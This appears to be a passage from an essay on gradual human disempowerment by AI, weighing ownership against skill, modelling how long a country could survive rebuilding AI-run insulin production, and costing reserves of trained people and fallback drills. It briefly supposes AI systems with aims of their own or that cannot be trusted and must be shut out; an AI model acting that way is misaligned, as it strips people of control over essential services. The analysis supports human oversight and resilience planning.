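Other writers think that power and ownership matter far more than skill. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that people would still own the companies and the computers after AI had taken their jobs. The owners would receive the income and could have AI invest it, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. The author expects power to end up with a small number of people unless the AI has aims of its own. On this view, a handover becomes irreversible when most people lose their property or their political rights, whether or not they have kept their skills.

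Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Millidge (2025), who argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power when the economy is growing very fast. England's landowners were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is limited because the landowners lost power to other people and most of them stayed comfortable. But ownership also depends on enforcement by courts and police. If AI ran those too, owners would be relying on it to respect their claims.

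The objection about power seems largely right. People who had lost a skill could order a training programme if they still had political power, but without that power they might have no way to use even the skills they had kept. Skill still affects power, though, because a government can credibly threaten to switch off an AI only if the country could cope without it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it has begun. This is reasonable for changes that people can see, but a profession's failure to train successors can go unnoticed until its last members retire.

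### Rebuild time and endurance

The practical test is whether the rebuild time is longer than the society's endurance, meaning how long it can manage without the service.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a country makes all its insulin in factories that AI has run for thirty years. Its government discovers that it can't trust the AI and shuts it out of the factories. Engineers need 24 months to restore full output under human control, but the country has only six months' supply in storage. People with type 1 diabetes can't live without insulin, so for them the loss of capability is irreversible.

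The government could make the stock last longer by reducing the need for insulin or by producing some straight away. The number of months the stock would last is

stock / (need − output)

with the stock in months of normal use, and need and output as shares of normal use. If doctors could move enough patients to other drugs to cut the need by a fifth, the stock would last 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 months. If staff could also run the factories by hand at half their normal output, it would last 6 / (0.8 − 0.5) = 20 months.

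Output would probably improve during the 24 months rather than jump to normal at the end. Suppose it rose steadily from half to full. It would reach 80 per cent after 14.4 months, and until then the stock would only have to cover a shrinking gap. In total this would use

½ × 0.3 × 14.4 = 2.2 months' supply.

| What the country can do | Stock runs out after | Length of the shortage |
|---|---|---|
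| Use its six months' stock | 6 months | 18 months |
| Also cut need by a fifth | 7.5 months | 16.5 months |
| Cut need by a fifth and raise output steadily from zero | 10 months | 9 months |
| Cut need by a fifth and produce half the normal output, with no improvement until month 24 | 20 months | 4 months |
| Cut need by a fifth and raise output steadily from half | Never | None |

The rebuild time is 24 months in every row, but the outcome ranges from mass death to an anxious year. Having some people who can run the factories, even badly, makes more difference than a bigger stockpile. If output stayed at zero until the factories were ready, doubling the stock and cutting need by a fifth would cover only 15 of the 24 months. Many services, such as emergency surgery and air traffic control, can't be stockpiled at all, so how long a country could hold out would depend almost entirely on how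 much of the work people could still do.

The same test helps answer the objection that people can reinvent whatever they once invented. They probably can, but they may not be able to wait as long as the first inventors did. When researchers in Toronto first extracted usable insulin in the early 1920s, no patient yet depended on it. Patients whom insulin might have saved died during delays in the work, but nobody lost a treatment that was already keeping them alive. If a country with a million people on insulin had to reinvent it, those people would have to go without it until the work was done. A modern city that had to reinvent its water treatment would face the same problem.

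The example assumes that everything outside the insulin factories keeps working, but the factories need electricity, glass vials and refrigerated lorries. If AI also ran the industries that supply these, engineers would have to restore some industries before they could start on others, and every industry would compete for the same few trainees. A country that rejected AI throughout its economy could therefore take far longer to restore each service than a country that took back only one.

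All this changes if the government can leave the AI running while people retrain. The work still gets done in the meantime, so it hardly matters whether rebuilding takes two years or thirty. If humanity decided against AI succession after a long reflection, and its AI systems still followed instructions, the loss of skill would make the decision slow and expensive to carry out but would not prevent people from doing so. The argument for irreversibility is strongest when people want the work back because the AI has failed or because they are afraid to keep using it.

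### What a reserve would cost

A society could guard against this by keeping some people in practice. They could provide a partial service, which would help the society hold out longer, and teach others, which would shorten the rebuild time. *AI Debris* (2026) notes that organisations often expect human ability to return by itself when they remove an AI system, so they may see no need for a reserve until it is too late to create one.

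American rules for nuclear power stations are an example of compulsory practice. To keep a licence active, a control-room operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before taking charge again. The minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11 per cent of a full-time job.

Suppose that a profession of 10,000 people handed its work to AI, and the country kept a reserve of 1,000. If careers lasted forty years and the first ten were full-time training, the reserve would need 25 recruits a year and would have 250 trainees at any time. The other 750 could do other jobs and practise for 11 per cent of their time. The whole reserve would take up

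250 + (750 × 0.11) = about 330 full-time posts,

or 3.3 per cent of the original workforce. Three quarters of that would be for trainees. A country that paid only to keep its existing experts in practice would save most of the money, but it would have no reserve once they retired.

Nobody knows whether 11 per cent would be enough. Regulators wrote the rule for operators in stations that people still run, and a reservist would have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. Some patients might also get worse care from trainees than from the AI. If AI had taken most jobs, it would be easy to find people with time to spare, but it might be harder to persuade them to spend ten years learning work they would probably never have to do in earnest.

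Regular exercises could show whether the reserve worked. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a forum post about hospitals and chemical plants, suggests asking whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. Managers would decide in advance what should make staff switch the AI off and who could give the order. They would then time how long staff took to bring the plant under stable manual control, aiming for perhaps 30 minutes. After an incident, the AI would at first only advise while people ran the plant. This is one author's proposal and no regulator requires it, but it would expose organisations that have never tried their written manual procedure.

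However, a 72-hour exercise would be a poor test of readiness for a longer break. A crew might keep a chemical plant safe for three days by running it slowly and putting off repairs, but to run it for three years they would need maintenance engineers, suppliers and new recruits. The insulin factories would have passed a three-day test by using up their stock. Countries would need occasional longer trials for services that take a long time to rebuild, perhaps by having people run one plant in ten permanently.

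Paying for all this would be politically difficult, because a reserve looks wasteful in any year when nothing goes wrong. Sahoo wants constitutions to protect such budgets, so that only a large majority of legislators could cut them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a restriction on AI costs, the harder people will try to get round it, and that countries which accept the cost may fall behind those that don't. *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* puts the chance that relying on AI will lead to lasting disempowerment at about 40 per cent, which is a personal guess, and describes regular practice as a small effort compared with that risk. That is true for someone who writes a few emails unaided, but a hospital would have to give up staff time and equipment.

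A reserve of skilled people makes most sense for services that can't be stockpiled, that people can't manage without for long and that would take years to rebuild. Electricity, clean water and emergency medicine clearly qualify. Insulin production would too, unless several countries made insulin independently and were willing to share it. Most translation and office work would not, because people could put up with slow or clumsy service while they relearned it. Skills such as teaching and repairing machinery also deserve protection, because people need them to recover other skills. So does the ability to inspect AI systems and shut them down safely, since people might need it before they could take back anything else.
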